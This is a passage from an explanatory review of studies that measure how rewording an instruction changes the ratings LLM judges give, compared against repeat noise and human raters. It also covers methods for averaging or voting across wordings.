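The 880 items come from four collections that people had already labelled:

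- Factuality (250 items): the judge says whether a statement is correct, YES or NO.
- Coherence (250 items): the judge rates how well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5.
- Relevance (250 items): the judge picks which of two passages, A or B, better answers a medical query.
- Preference (130 items): the judge picks the better of two chatbot replies, A or B.

In the last two tasks, every pair appears in both orders, so a judge can't do well by always picking the first option. Bellibatlu and colleagues also tried picking the longer text and picking the passage that shares more words with the query, but neither method reliably beat chance.

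The twenty-five judges come from eight vendors: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and Zhipu. Most are small or medium-sized models. All but Claude Opus 4.7 ran at temperature zero, and the researchers switched off reasoning where the provider allowed it.

Each task has five templates, which make ten possible pairs, and each item gets one of those pairs. One coherence template reads "Score this text's coherence: 1 (incoherent) through 5 (very coherent). Give only the number." Another begins "How coherent is the following text?" and continues "Score it 1-5 (1 = incoherent, 5 = very coherent). Number only." Both use the same scale and endpoint labels, and both are followed by the summary to be rated. The main difference is that the first is worded as an instruction and the second opens with a question.

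The benchmark measures how often a change of wording changes the answer. Because each item appears under only one pair of templates, it can't show which template produces the highest ratings or which pair changes the answer most often.

### Subtracting the noise

Call a judge's two answers to item i under the first wording a(i) and a′(i), and its two answers under the second b(i) and b′(i). Let same(x, y) be 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. With n items,

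paraphrase agreement = (1/n) Σ same(a(i), b(i)),

repeat agreement = (1/2n) Σ [same(a(i), a′(i)) + same(b(i), b′(i))],

wording effect = paraphrase agreement − repeat agreement.

A wording effect of −0.10 means that answers match ten percentage points less often across wordings than across repeats.

Bellibatlu and colleagues trace the agreement rate to several earlier works. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), the oldest of these, tested BERT and similar models, now long out of date, on sentences with a blank to fill. A consistent model would name the same television network after "Homeland premiered on" as after "Homeland originally aired on". BERT-large gave matching answers for 61% of such pairs.

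Elazar and colleagues measured correctness separately from consistency. A dummy program that always gave the most common answer was perfectly consistent but only 23% accurate. JudgeSense does not measure correctness, but no judge got its score by giving the same answer to everything. On coherence, every judge used at least four of the five ratings.

The subtraction has a simple mathematical meaning. For one item, suppose the judge gives answer k with probability p(k) under the first wording and q(k) under the second. At temperature zero, one answer would ideally have probability 1, but rounding differences on a shared server can spread the probability over several. If separate calls are independent, two answers under the first wording match with probability Σ p(k)², two under the second match with probability Σ q(k)², and one answer from each wording matches with probability Σ p(k)q(k). The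 expected wording effect for the item is therefore

Σ p(k)q(k) − ½ [Σ p(k)² + Σ q(k)²].

Since (p − q)² = p² − 2pq + q², this is the same as

−½ Σ (p(k) − q(k))².

Averaged over all items, the wording effect is minus half the expected squared distance between the two answer distributions.

If a judge always answers 3 under one wording and always 4 under the other, the squared differences are both 1, and the effect is −1. If it instead answers 3 and 4 equally often under the first wording but always 4 under the second, the squared differences are both 0.25, and the effect is −0.25. Counting matches gives the same result. Repeat agreement is 0.5 for the first wording and 1 for the second, which averages 0.75, and paraphrase agreement is 0.5, or 0.25 lower.

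In the second example, an experimenter who repeated only the first wording would compare 0.5 with 0.5 and find no effect, while one who repeated only the second would find an effect of −0.5.

A squared distance is never negative, so the true effect can't be above zero. Estimates sometimes come out slightly positive, but only by chance.

### A smaller effect from a noisier judge

The coherence results for two of the judges look like this:

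| Judge | Paraphrase agreement | Repeat agreement | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.616 | 0.670 | −0.054 |

When Haiku got the same prompt again, it changed its rating only about once in 500 comparisons (a repeat agreement of 0.998). But when the wording changed, it gave a different rating to about 52 of the 250 summaries. Since its ratings so rarely changed on repeats, nearly all of those changes must come from the wording.

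DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a wording effect only about a quarter as large, but a user who wants a repeatable score would still be better off with Haiku. DeepSeek changed its rating for about 96 of the 250 summaries when the wording changed, and it changed about a third of its ratings even when the prompt stayed the same. The small effect means that rewording added little to the instability already there.

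It also can't show that the wording has little influence inside the model. Noise spreads each answer distribution over several ratings, which makes the two distributions overlap more and shrinks the squared distance between them. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, describe this with a model of a judge that has only two possible answers. Under one wording the first answer leads by a fixed margin, and under the other the second answer leads by the same margin. If that margin is 1, raising the temperature has the following effect:

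| Temperature | Repeat agreement | Paraphrase agreement | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.210 | −0.580 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.393 | −0.214 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.470 | −0.060 |

The wording shifts the logits by the same amount in every row. Only the noise differs, and that is enough to reduce a complete reversal to an effect about the size of DeepSeek's. Server noise at temperature zero works slightly differently from random sampling, but it can blur the two distributions in the same way.

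Feng and colleagues found the pattern in a real judge too. They had Qwen3.6-27B compare 40 pairs of responses under 48 wordings of the instruction, and used repeated calls to correct for noise. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 almost eliminated the disagreement between repeated calls, but their corrected measure of the wording's influence rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Verdicts under different wordings matched 71% of the time at temperature 0, up from 57% at temperature 1, so the wording would seem to matter less if judged by that figure alone.

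Bellibatlu and colleagues saw a similar case when they ran Haiku through an agent harness, a program that manages a model's work on longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, Haiku's repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684 and paraphrase agreement from 0.792 to 0.560. The wording effect shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, even though the model, summaries and templates were the same and the ratings became less consistent by both measures.

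JudgeSense therefore does not interpret any wording effect where repeat agreement is below 0.90. It reports these results but leaves them out of the averages, which excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task that have a result, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash on coherence.

The rule is sensible, but noise can also affect results for judges with repeat agreement above 0.90. Of the judges that met that threshold on coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the smallest wording effect, at −0.062, with repeat agreement of 0.902. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest, at −0.332, with perfect repeat agreement. Gemini's noise may explain some of this difference, so it would be rash to call Gemini the judge least affected by wording.

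### Averages across judges and vendors

The average effect was negative on all four tasks:

| Task | Judges counted | Vendors | Average wording effect | Standard error, by vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 6 | −0.181 | 0.026 |
| Factuality | 24 | 8 | −0.057 | 0.012 |
| Preference | 20 | 7 | −0.045 | 0.012 |
| Relevance | 24 | 8 | −0.034 | 0.010 |

For a judge that always gives the same rating to the same prompt, −0.181 would mean that rewording alone changes 18 of every 100 ratings, which is a lot for instructions meant to be interchangeable. On relevance, the equivalent is three or four answers in 100.

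All four averages differ from zero by more than chance would explain. This is not very informative, because the formula makes the effect negative whenever two wordings produce even slightly different distributions, so a test with enough data would almost always reject zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore test whether each effect is larger than 0.02, the smallest change they consider to matter in practice.

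The answer depends on whether each judge counts as independent evidence. Three of them are Qwen3 models of different sizes, which share a vendor, a generation and presumably much of their training, so they may well react to a phrase for the same reason. When the researchers treated every judge as independent, all four tasks cleared the threshold. They then clustered the judges by vendor, which means calculating the uncertainty as if each vendor, not each model, were a separate source of evidence. That made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. Coherence and factuality still cleared the threshold, but preference narrowly missed it after a correction for running four tests, and relevance missed it clearly.

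This doesn't show that wording has a negligible effect on the preference and relevance tasks. On each task, thirteen individual results came from samples too small to detect an effect of the size measured. The averages are the best available estimates, and both are above 0.02, but they draw on too few independent vendors to rule out a smaller effect.

Results from a single vendor's judges can mislead. In an earlier analysis of three Anthropic judges, Bellibatlu and colleagues concluded that the task affects stability more than the choice of judge does. Those three judges turned out to be unusually alike. With twenty-five judges, the differences between judges are about as large as the differences between tasks, and the researchers have withdrawn the claim.

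### Most changed ratings move by one point

Coherence is the only task with more than two possible answers, which could explain much of its larger effect. To test this, Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to two values after the fact, counting 4 and 5 as high and 1, 2 and 3 as low. The average effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074.

Merging ratings was almost certain to reduce the effect on coherence, because when a judge always gives the same rating to the same prompt, merging can remove disagreements but can't create any. The size of the fall, about 59%, suggests that most of the effect comes from the number of ratings available. The remaining effect is about 1.3 times the effect on factuality, down from about three times.

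The exact share depends on where the scale is cut. With the cut between 3 and 4, a change from 3 to 4 counts but a change from 4 to 5 doesn't, so a different cut would give a different result. The judges also still chose from five options. They might behave differently if asked for only "high" or "low", but nobody tested that.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also conclude that most changed ratings moved by a single point. They base this on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point change counts four times as much as a one-point change. Across the twenty-five judges, the median share of identical ratings was 0.760 and the median weighted kappa was 0.820. The two numbers are on different scales, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence.

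A rough calculation for one judge makes the conclusion more convincing. Gemma 4 31B gave identical ratings 84.8% of the time and had a weighted kappa of 0.941. If its average rating is the same under both wordings,

weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared change) / (2 × variance of the ratings).

Gemma changed 15.2% of its ratings. If every change was one point, the mean squared change is 0.152, and the formula gives a variance of about 1.3, which is ordinary for a five-point scale. If every change was two points, the mean squared change is 0.608 and the variance would have to be about 5.2, but ratings from 1 to 5 can't have a variance above 4. Even if Gemma had spread its ratings evenly over the scale, fewer than a fifth of its changes could have been two points.

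So when a synonym changes a judge's rating, the new rating is typically a neighbouring one. One would expect this pattern if the margins at the token that sets the score were small. However, JudgeSense doesn't record logits, so it can't confirm that the changed ratings were the ones with small margins.

Judging by the human labels, many of the summaries seem hard to score exactly. Each label is the average of three annotators' ratings, rounded to a whole number. The most accurate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the label 45% of the time, and a program that always answered 4 would have matched it 35% of the time. A judge could put the summaries in roughly the right order and still miss many labels by a point. A one-point shift may do little harm to someone comparing summaries if it is averaged over hundreds of items, but it matters much more if a single summary needs a 4 to pass.

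### No sign that larger Qwen3 models are steadier

The three Qwen3 judges allow a fairer comparison of model size than judges from different vendors, whose training also differs. They come from the same generation and have 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. From smallest to largest, their wording effects were −0.060, −0.042 and −0.044 on factuality, and −0.032, −0.004 and −0.036 on relevance. On relevance, the middle model was the steadiest and the largest was the least steady.

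On preference, the 8-billion-parameter model was too noisy to count, and the effect shrank from −0.050 to −0.027 between the two larger models. On coherence, where wording matters most, only the largest model gave repeatable enough answers to count. Its effect was −0.272, but one result can't show a trend. Overall, a fourfold increase in size brought no consistent improvement on two tasks with small effects, though it did make the models' answers more repeatable. These results don't show how models many times larger would behave.

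### Reasons for caution

No independent rater has checked that paired templates ask for the same judgement, but the coherence pairs seem among the most likely to do so, because all five templates use the word "coherence" or "coherent" and label the ends of the scale identically. Changing a command to a question seems a poor reason for a fifth of the summaries to get a different rating.

Unreadable answers may also inflate the measured effects. The researchers left out outright refusals but counted any other reply that didn't fit the required format as a disagreement. On relevance, Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the requests and also gave many malformed replies, 33% under one set of wordings and 12% under the other. That difference could look like a change of judgement, when it is a failure to follow the format. Sonnet's repeat agreement on this task was 0.789, so the 0.90 rule excluded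 it, but a judge with a milder form of the problem could still be included. There is a wider dispute over whether rigid scoring produces much of the reported sensitivity to wording, though it mostly concerns benchmark accuracy.

The researchers disclose that they chose the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first judge's results, which could have influenced their choice. They add that only coherence would have passed at a threshold of 0.05. The factuality finding therefore depends more on the threshold than the coherence finding does, since the latter would hold at any reasonable threshold.

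Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items were written into the program's code, although the paper described them as coming from established benchmarks. The correct option always came first in the two tasks with paired choices, so a judge that answered A every time looked perfect.

The rebuilt version had new faults before its release. The program assigned templates in step with the alternation of true and false statements, so a prompt's wording gave away the answer. Some chatbot replies appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, so a consistent judge would be marked wrong. An attempt to balance reply lengths left one group of comparisons much harder than the other. The researchers fixed all three faults and published every judge's answers, so outsiders can recalculate the results. Still, every check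 that wasn't designed to find a particular fault had missed it, and there could be others.

None of the judges is an OpenAI model. The researchers had planned to reach the GPT models through a subscription service that doesn't disclose its decoding settings, but decided that the results wouldn't be comparable. They also had to drop two of OpenAI's open models because the free service they used was too slow.

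### Two experiments with OpenAI judges

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, both now old, on ten questions with two candidate responses each. One prompt began by calling the model an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator. Yagubyan ran each prompt 20 times per question and found that the two prompts produced different majority verdicts on two of the ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

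A majority of 20 runs is much less noisy than a single answer, but it can still change by chance when the vote is close. Yagubyan's simulations suggest that a 20-run majority matches a 50-run majority about 97% of the time. At that rate, chance would probably account for one or two of the five changes. The rest suggest that the prompt matters, but they come from only ten questions. The prompts also aren't synonymous, since one lists helpfulness, correctness and completeness as criteria and the other tells the model to think step by step. The main experiments ran at temperature 1, so they provide little evidence about greedy decoding.

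An experiment in Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) is closer to the design of JudgeSense. Yorke used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero to compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, and repeated every set-up. With the default instructions, the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) differed between identical runs on 21.2% of prompts. Under the JudgeSense rule, a judge this noisy would be hard to interpret.

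Yorke subtracted the average noise of the two set-ups from the change between them, the same calculation as in JudgeSense with the sign reversed. The share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher with new criteria that put accuracy first than with repetition, and 28.2 points higher when the judge was asked for a verdict without reasoning. Both changes alter what the judge has to do, so neither figure measures the effect of a synonym.

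The second comparison shows how much the baseline can matter. The judge that gave only a verdict was far steadier, with outcomes changing on 5.6% of prompts between repeats. Yorke would have found an effect of 20.5 points by subtracting only the default set-up's noise, and 36.0 points by subtracting only the other set-up's noise.

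## Five wordings of one judging instruction, compared with human raters

JudgeSense puts each item to a judge in two wordings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) used five, and also had people rate answers under reworded instructions. The researchers, who work at the freelancing company Upwork, conclude that rewording changes models' ratings far more than people's. Their data clearly show the effect on models, but the evidence for the comparison with people is much weaker.

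### How similar the five wordings are

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B, none of them among the strongest models today. They rated conversations, answers to questions and summaries from 12 datasets, using six kinds of judging instruction. Not every instruction suits every dataset, so there were 33 combinations of instruction and dataset. With five models and five wordings for each combination, there were 825 conditions.

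The temperature was 0.00001 rather than zero, but decoding was still greedy in practice. Even if the top two tokens' logits differ by only 0.0001, the second token has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen.

For each instruction, the researchers kept the original and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases. One wording is "Is the response understandable?" and another is a question about whether the response is clear and easy to comprehend. Human reviewers checked that the paraphrases kept the intended meaning. Three models then rated how similar each pair of prompts was, and their average ratings were between 79% and 84%. sBERT, a program that compares the meanings of sentences, gave an average similarity of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, although the prompts had relatively few words in common. Three annotators per pair also judged whether the two prompts called for the same task, and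 their average score was 76 out of 100.

A score of 76 is consistent with real differences between prompts, and some of the published prompts do differ. The instructions for rating a response from 1 to 10 name different criteria. One lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, another lists accuracy and completeness, and a third lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. An accurate but confusing response could reasonably get a different rating under each. For some of the summary ratings, one of the five wordings includes a reference summary that the others leave out. The five prompts on groundedness are much closer to synonyms, since all of them are about whether the evidence supports the answer.

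### Agreement corrected for chance

Two sets of answers can match often just because one answer is very common. Kappa corrects for this. If p(o) is the observed share of matching answers and p(e) is the share one would expect by chance, then

kappa = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e)).

Suppose two judges each answer YES or NO to 100 items under wordings A and B.

| | YES under both | YES under A only | YES under B only | NO under both | Observed match | Chance match | Kappa |
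|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Judge 2 | 75 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.22 |

Judge 1 answers YES half the time under each wording, so its answers under two wordings would match by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 of the items. Judge 2 answers YES 85% of the time, so its chance figure is higher, at 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Rewording changed 20 answers for each judge, yet their kappas differ widely. A low kappa can therefore come from many changed answers or from a set of items that mostly get the same answer.

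Subasic and colleagues mainly use Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to more than two sets of answers. It counts every mismatch equally, so a change from 7 to 8 lowers kappa as much as a change from 2 to 8.

### What rewording did to the ratings

When the researchers sent identical prompts five times, on 100 samples per model, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40. Repeating the identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7 gave 0.39, so rewording reduced agreement about as much as raising the temperature did.

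| What the judge rates | Scale | Average kappa across wordings | Range over the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is grounded in evidence | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
| Answer is correct | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
| Response is interesting | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
| Response is specific | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Response matches a reference in content | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |
| Response is understandable | Yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
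| Overall quality of a response | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Quality of a dialogue response | Yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |

The effect of wording varied widely. Kimi-K2.5's groundedness ratings had a kappa of 0.90 across wordings, only 0.01 below its baseline for repeated prompts, and GPT-oss-120B's kappa for correctness fell by only 0.04. Each judge's ratings were most consistent where the instruction gave it something definite to check.

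The 0.28 for ratings from 1 to 10 is a poor measure of sensitivity to synonyms. The criteria change with the wording, and the judge writes an explanation before its score, which gives the replies more chances to diverge. The scale also has ten possible scores, and kappa counts even a one-point difference as complete disagreement. JudgeSense found that most of the ratings that changed moved by one point. If that holds here, many of these disagreements are small.

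The yes-or-no results probably look worse than they are for a different reason. The original wording matched the majority verdict of the five wordings in 94.7% of yes-or-no cases, but the four kappas in the table average only 0.34. This would happen if one answer were much more common than the other, as with Judge 2 above. For instance, most responses in these datasets may well be understandable.

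### Where the headline figure of 0.24 comes from

Subasic and colleagues repeatedly say in their text that kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.24, not to 0.40, and they never explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that 0.24 pools the five models as well as the five wordings, so it also counts disagreements between models, such as GPT-4o and Llama.

According to a chart caption in the paper, its agreement figures cover both models and prompts. The text also gives a kappa of 0.214 for yes-or-no tasks and 0.28 for the rest, which average about 0.25, while the corresponding averages in the main table are 0.34 and 0.46. The paper reports an "overlap" of 0.32 for yes-or-no tasks. This must be the share of items on which all the answers were the same, because the share of matching pairs among five yes-or-no answers is always at least four out of ten. If only 32% of items got the same answer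 from one model under all five wordings, it would be odd for the original wording to match the majority 94.7% of the time. The 0.32 is easier to explain if it covers 25 answers from five models, since unanimity would then be rarer.

If this is right, the 0.40 in the main table is a better figure than 0.24 to compare with 0.89, which describes models repeating themselves. The 0.40 measures the effect of wording on each model.

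### Similar sentences did not agree more

In this experiment, the closeness in meaning between paraphrases, as measured by sBERT similarity, did not help predict agreement. Its average correlation with kappa was −0.11, which is within the range of chance. But nearly all the similarities fell between 0.92 and 0.95, a range too narrow to show whether much looser paraphrases would do worse. sBERT also gave high similarity to prompts that name different criteria, so it is a weak check on whether two instructions are equivalent.

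The researchers also looked for features of a prompt, such as the role it assigns to the judge or the strictness of its format, that were associated with higher agreement, but found none that were consistently. They measured agreement between different models under the same prompt, so the result provides little evidence about which features keep one model's scores steady across wordings.

Subasic and colleagues' evidence that wording sensitivity persists in newer models has a similar weakness. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agreed well on objective tasks (kappa 0.82) but poorly on summaries (0.25). Two models can disagree about summaries even if neither is sensitive to wording.

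### Do people's ratings shift too?

Ten human annotators, recruited through a freelancing agency, rated 650 data points. They worked from the same reworded instructions as the models, and at least three annotators rated each example. Fleiss' kappa for their ratings was 0.80.

The human raters' 0.80 is hard to compare with the models' 0.40. The researchers say they normalised the human figures to a scale from 0 to 1, but they give no formula. Kappa can be as low as −1, and a common way to rescale such a measure is to add 1 and halve the result. If they did this, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60, and the gap between people and models is 0.20 rather than 0.40.

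The human figure also includes disagreements between different people, while the model figure compares each model only with itself. That should make people look less consistent than they are. Memory may make them look more consistent. The researchers ensured that nobody rated the same example under two instructions in a row, which implies that some people saw an example more than once and could have remembered their earlier rating, whereas a model keeps no memory between calls. The study also doesn't report how often people changed a rating when the instruction stayed the same, so we can't subtract that noise from the human figure.

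Subasic and colleagues cite two older papers as evidence that rewording guidelines lowers human agreement only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.72 in one case and by about 0.11 in the other. The abstract of the first, *NoSta-D Named Entity Annotation for German* by Benikova, Biemann and Reznicek, describes how they built a collection of German text with the names marked. They refined their guidelines along the way, which is different from paraphrasing them. The abstract of the second, *Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language* by Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie, reports a study of how well annotators agreed on news articles. Neither abstract mentions a test of reworded instructions, so the two figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

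Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested the same changes to an instruction on people and models. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to classify the emotion in it. Each person saw only one version of the instruction per task, so remembering another version could not influence their answers. Ten people answered each combination of text and instruction, and each of five models answered it 100 times at temperature 0.6.

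People's answers changed significantly when the researchers replaced the set of labels. Their answers on offensiveness also changed significantly when the researchers reversed the order of the labels or asked for a confidence score. The only synonym change tested on people, a small edit to a conjunction, had no significant effect. It had little effect on the models too. The distance between their answers with and without the edit was between 0.02 and 0.10, where 0 means no difference, compared with as much as 0.57 for some label changes. The edit was therefore too slight to show whether synonyms affect people less than models.

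The average distance was higher for people than for the models, 0.32 against 0.22, but this doesn't show that people are more sensitive. Two samples of ten answers will differ a good deal by chance, and the human average stayed close to 0.3 for nearly every kind of edit, including those with no significant effect.

Larger changes to a task allow a firmer comparison between models and human raters. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for labelling tweets as offensive language or hate speech. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalysed those ratings and had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets. They gave the models the same definitions and basic instructions throughout, but varied whether they asked about both categories together, whether they included one tweet or six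 in a prompt, and whether they requested a confidence score.

The share of tweets labelled offensive varied across versions of the instruction with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points for the models and 3.3 for people. For hate speech the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. The models therefore varied 1.4 times as much as people for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech, though the two groups did not get exactly the same versions. Asking about both categories together lowered the share that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7. A researcher who pretests an instruction on people can't assume that a model will react the same way.

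Reiter and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.91 when they repeated a prompt and 0.76 when they changed the design of the task. The 0.76 is nearly twice the average in the Prompt Lottery study, even though Reiter and colleagues made more substantial changes and used a temperature of 1. The tasks and models differ, and Reiter and colleagues compared the most common label from three runs, which removes some noise. But they always gave the models the same definition of what to look for. Some of the low agreement in the Prompt Lottery study probably comes from wordings that define the quality differently or hardly define it at all.

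### Steady correlations and unstable rankings

Whether changed ratings matter depends on how they are used. Subasic and colleagues correlated the judges' scores with public human scores on three datasets. The best wording's correlation was 0.02 higher than the original's on two datasets and no higher on the third, so by this measure the choice of wording hardly matters.

The researchers then had one judge score four models' answers under all five wordings, and ranked the models by their scores. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

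| Task | Average tau | Rewordings that changed the top model | Changes in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Dialogue on set topics | 0.83 | 1 of 4 | 10.0% |
| Dialogue with personas | 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 10.0% |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 2 of 4 | 40.0% |
| Correct answers on SQuAD | 0.18 | 3 of 4 | 43.3% |

On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third depending on how the instruction was worded, and a Qwen model from first to fourth.

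The correlations and the rankings come mostly from different datasets. Only the topic-based dialogues appear in both, and there the correlation changed by 0.02 and the ranks by 10%. Nobody reported how well the judge's SQuAD scores matched human ones, so the steady correlations are not evidence about that task.

Even on a single dataset, the ranking of models can change while the judge's correlation with human scores stays steady. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two models, and model X averages 4.50 while model Y averages 4.48. A new wording raises three of Y's scores by one point. Y now averages 4.51 and leads, although 197 of the 200 scores are the same and their correlation with human scores has barely changed. This is possible because correlation depends on whether better answers tend to get higher scores across the whole set, while a few scores can decide the ranking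 of closely matched models.

Two wordings can also match human scores equally well without being interchangeable, because they can still disagree with each other. If each has a correlation of r with the human scores, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2r² − 1. For r = 0.49, the highest value in these results, that limit is −0.52, though real judges are unlikely to come anywhere near it.

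Agreement on individual ratings is also a poor guide to how stable the rankings are. Correctness on SQuAD was one of only two combinations of task and dataset where average kappa reached 0.61, a common threshold for acceptable agreement, yet its ranking was the least stable. The ranking for everyday dialogues never changed, even though they used the 1-to-10 prompts, which had some of the lowest kappas. A wording that makes a judge stricter with every model lowers kappa without changing the models' order. Four capable models may also be nearly tied on simple reading questions, so small shifts could reorder them. The researchers did not report how much the rankings changed when they repeated the same prompt, so noise may account for some of the reversals.

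In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of a judging prompt and had it compare four models of similar ability. The ranking changed in 36% of the versions. Some versions produced higher scores for all four models, which does not by itself change the ranking. Rankings of models by benchmark accuracy also change with wording, but the way answers are scored may contribute to those changes.

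### Averaging and voting over wordings

An obvious remedy is to score each item under several wordings and combine the results. Subasic and colleagues compared four ways to do this:

- **Average:** take the mean of the five scores.
- **Most common score:** take whichever score appears most often, even if only two wordings gave it.
- **Plurality:** take a score only if more than half the wordings gave it, and otherwise leave the item out. (This is what most people would call a majority.)
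- **Plurality, then average:** use the majority score where there is one and the mean where there isn't.

When the five wordings give an item scores of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the average is 3.6 and the plurality score is 3. When the scores are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, none has a majority, so the plurality method drops the item, while the last method gives it the average, 3.4. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with human scores.

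| Dataset | Most common score | Average | Plurality | Plurality, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Plurality has the highest correlations on all three, and the researchers recommend it. But on tasks with more than two possible scores, only 59% of items had a majority. Plurality leaves out the other 41%, which are presumably the hardest to score, so its correlations describe an easier set of items. With those items included, as in the last column, voting scores 0.07 higher than a plain average on Upheld, but 0.04 lower on Topical-Chat and 0.02 lower on LLM-Arena. The gain on Upheld is uncertain, because both methods have the same 95% confidence interval, from 0.48 to 0.62.

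Dropping items can make sense if a person will score them instead. Someone who needs a score for every item has no good reason here to prefer voting to a plain average.

The average itself does look useful. It correlated with human scores at 0.54 or 0.55, while the best single wording reached between 0.44 and 0.49. A simple formula explains why. If n wordings each have a correlation of r with human scores and ρ with one another, and their scores are equally spread out, then

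correlation of the average = r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With r = 0.48 and ρ = 0.7, averaging five wordings gives a correlation of 0.55. An unlimited number would give only 0.57, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. If ρ is 1, the wordings rank the items identically and averaging gains nothing. Averaging repeats of an identical prompt at temperature zero has roughly the same result.

Five calls with one wording at a higher temperature might work as well as five wordings, but Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test alternatives with the same budget. A probability-weighted score from a single call might also work, but nobody in these studies has compared it with an average over wordings.

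The main objection to using several wordings is the cost of the extra calls. Subasic and colleagues trained a small model to predict which items need more than one wording, and report that this cuts the average number of calls from five to two. Their calculation treats 69% as the share of all items that need only one call, but it is the share of stable items that the small model correctly identifies, and many items aren't stable. On tasks with more than two possible scores, the original wording matched the majority for only 44% of items. If that is the share of stable items, and the small model wrongly classifies 15% of the others as stable, as its reported error rate implies, about 39% of items need one call. By the same method, the average is then about three calls, which would still save 40%.

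Maia Polo and colleagues save more when the aim is to learn how average scores vary across wordings. They test each wording on a small, balanced sample of items and estimate the remaining results with a model from educational testing. For results that are either right or wrong, it has the form

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))),

where θ is higher for more favourable wordings and β is higher for harder items. Someone can estimate θ for one wording and β for one item even if the two never appeared together, in the same way that examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers. On a large multiple-choice benchmark, this gave accurate estimates for 100 wordings at the cost of testing two in full. The method also worked on their judging experiment, with about 2% of the 80,500 possible scores. It estimates the average score under each wording and is less suited to finding the individual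 items whose scores change.

How to combine scores from different wordings depends on what the combined number is for. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that developers who compare models in general should report the average over many paraphrases, while a company that will use one fixed prompt should look at each model's best one. These two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, two small models, both now old, tied for first place with 74% accuracy under their best wording but averaged 17% and 15%. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on new items, because the best of many wordings will have scored highest partly by luck.

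The same reasoning applies to judges. A company with a few hundred human scores can pick the wording that matches them best and check that choice on other human scores. Without human scores, it can't tell which wording is best, so averaging across wordings is safer. The paraphrases don't all have to be perfect if there are enough of them. Between 10% and 16% of the automatic paraphrases that Mizrahi and colleagues generated were faulty, but removing them barely changed how the models ranked. With only five wordings, one that changes the criteria makes up a fifth of the average, so it is worth reading them all first.

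An average also doesn't show how much the scores varied between wordings. Scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 have the same mean as 2, 3, 5, 5 and 5, but an item with the second set of scores is a much better candidate for a human check. Reporting the range requires no additional scoring.

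## Essay marks and score scales: changes that go beyond synonyms

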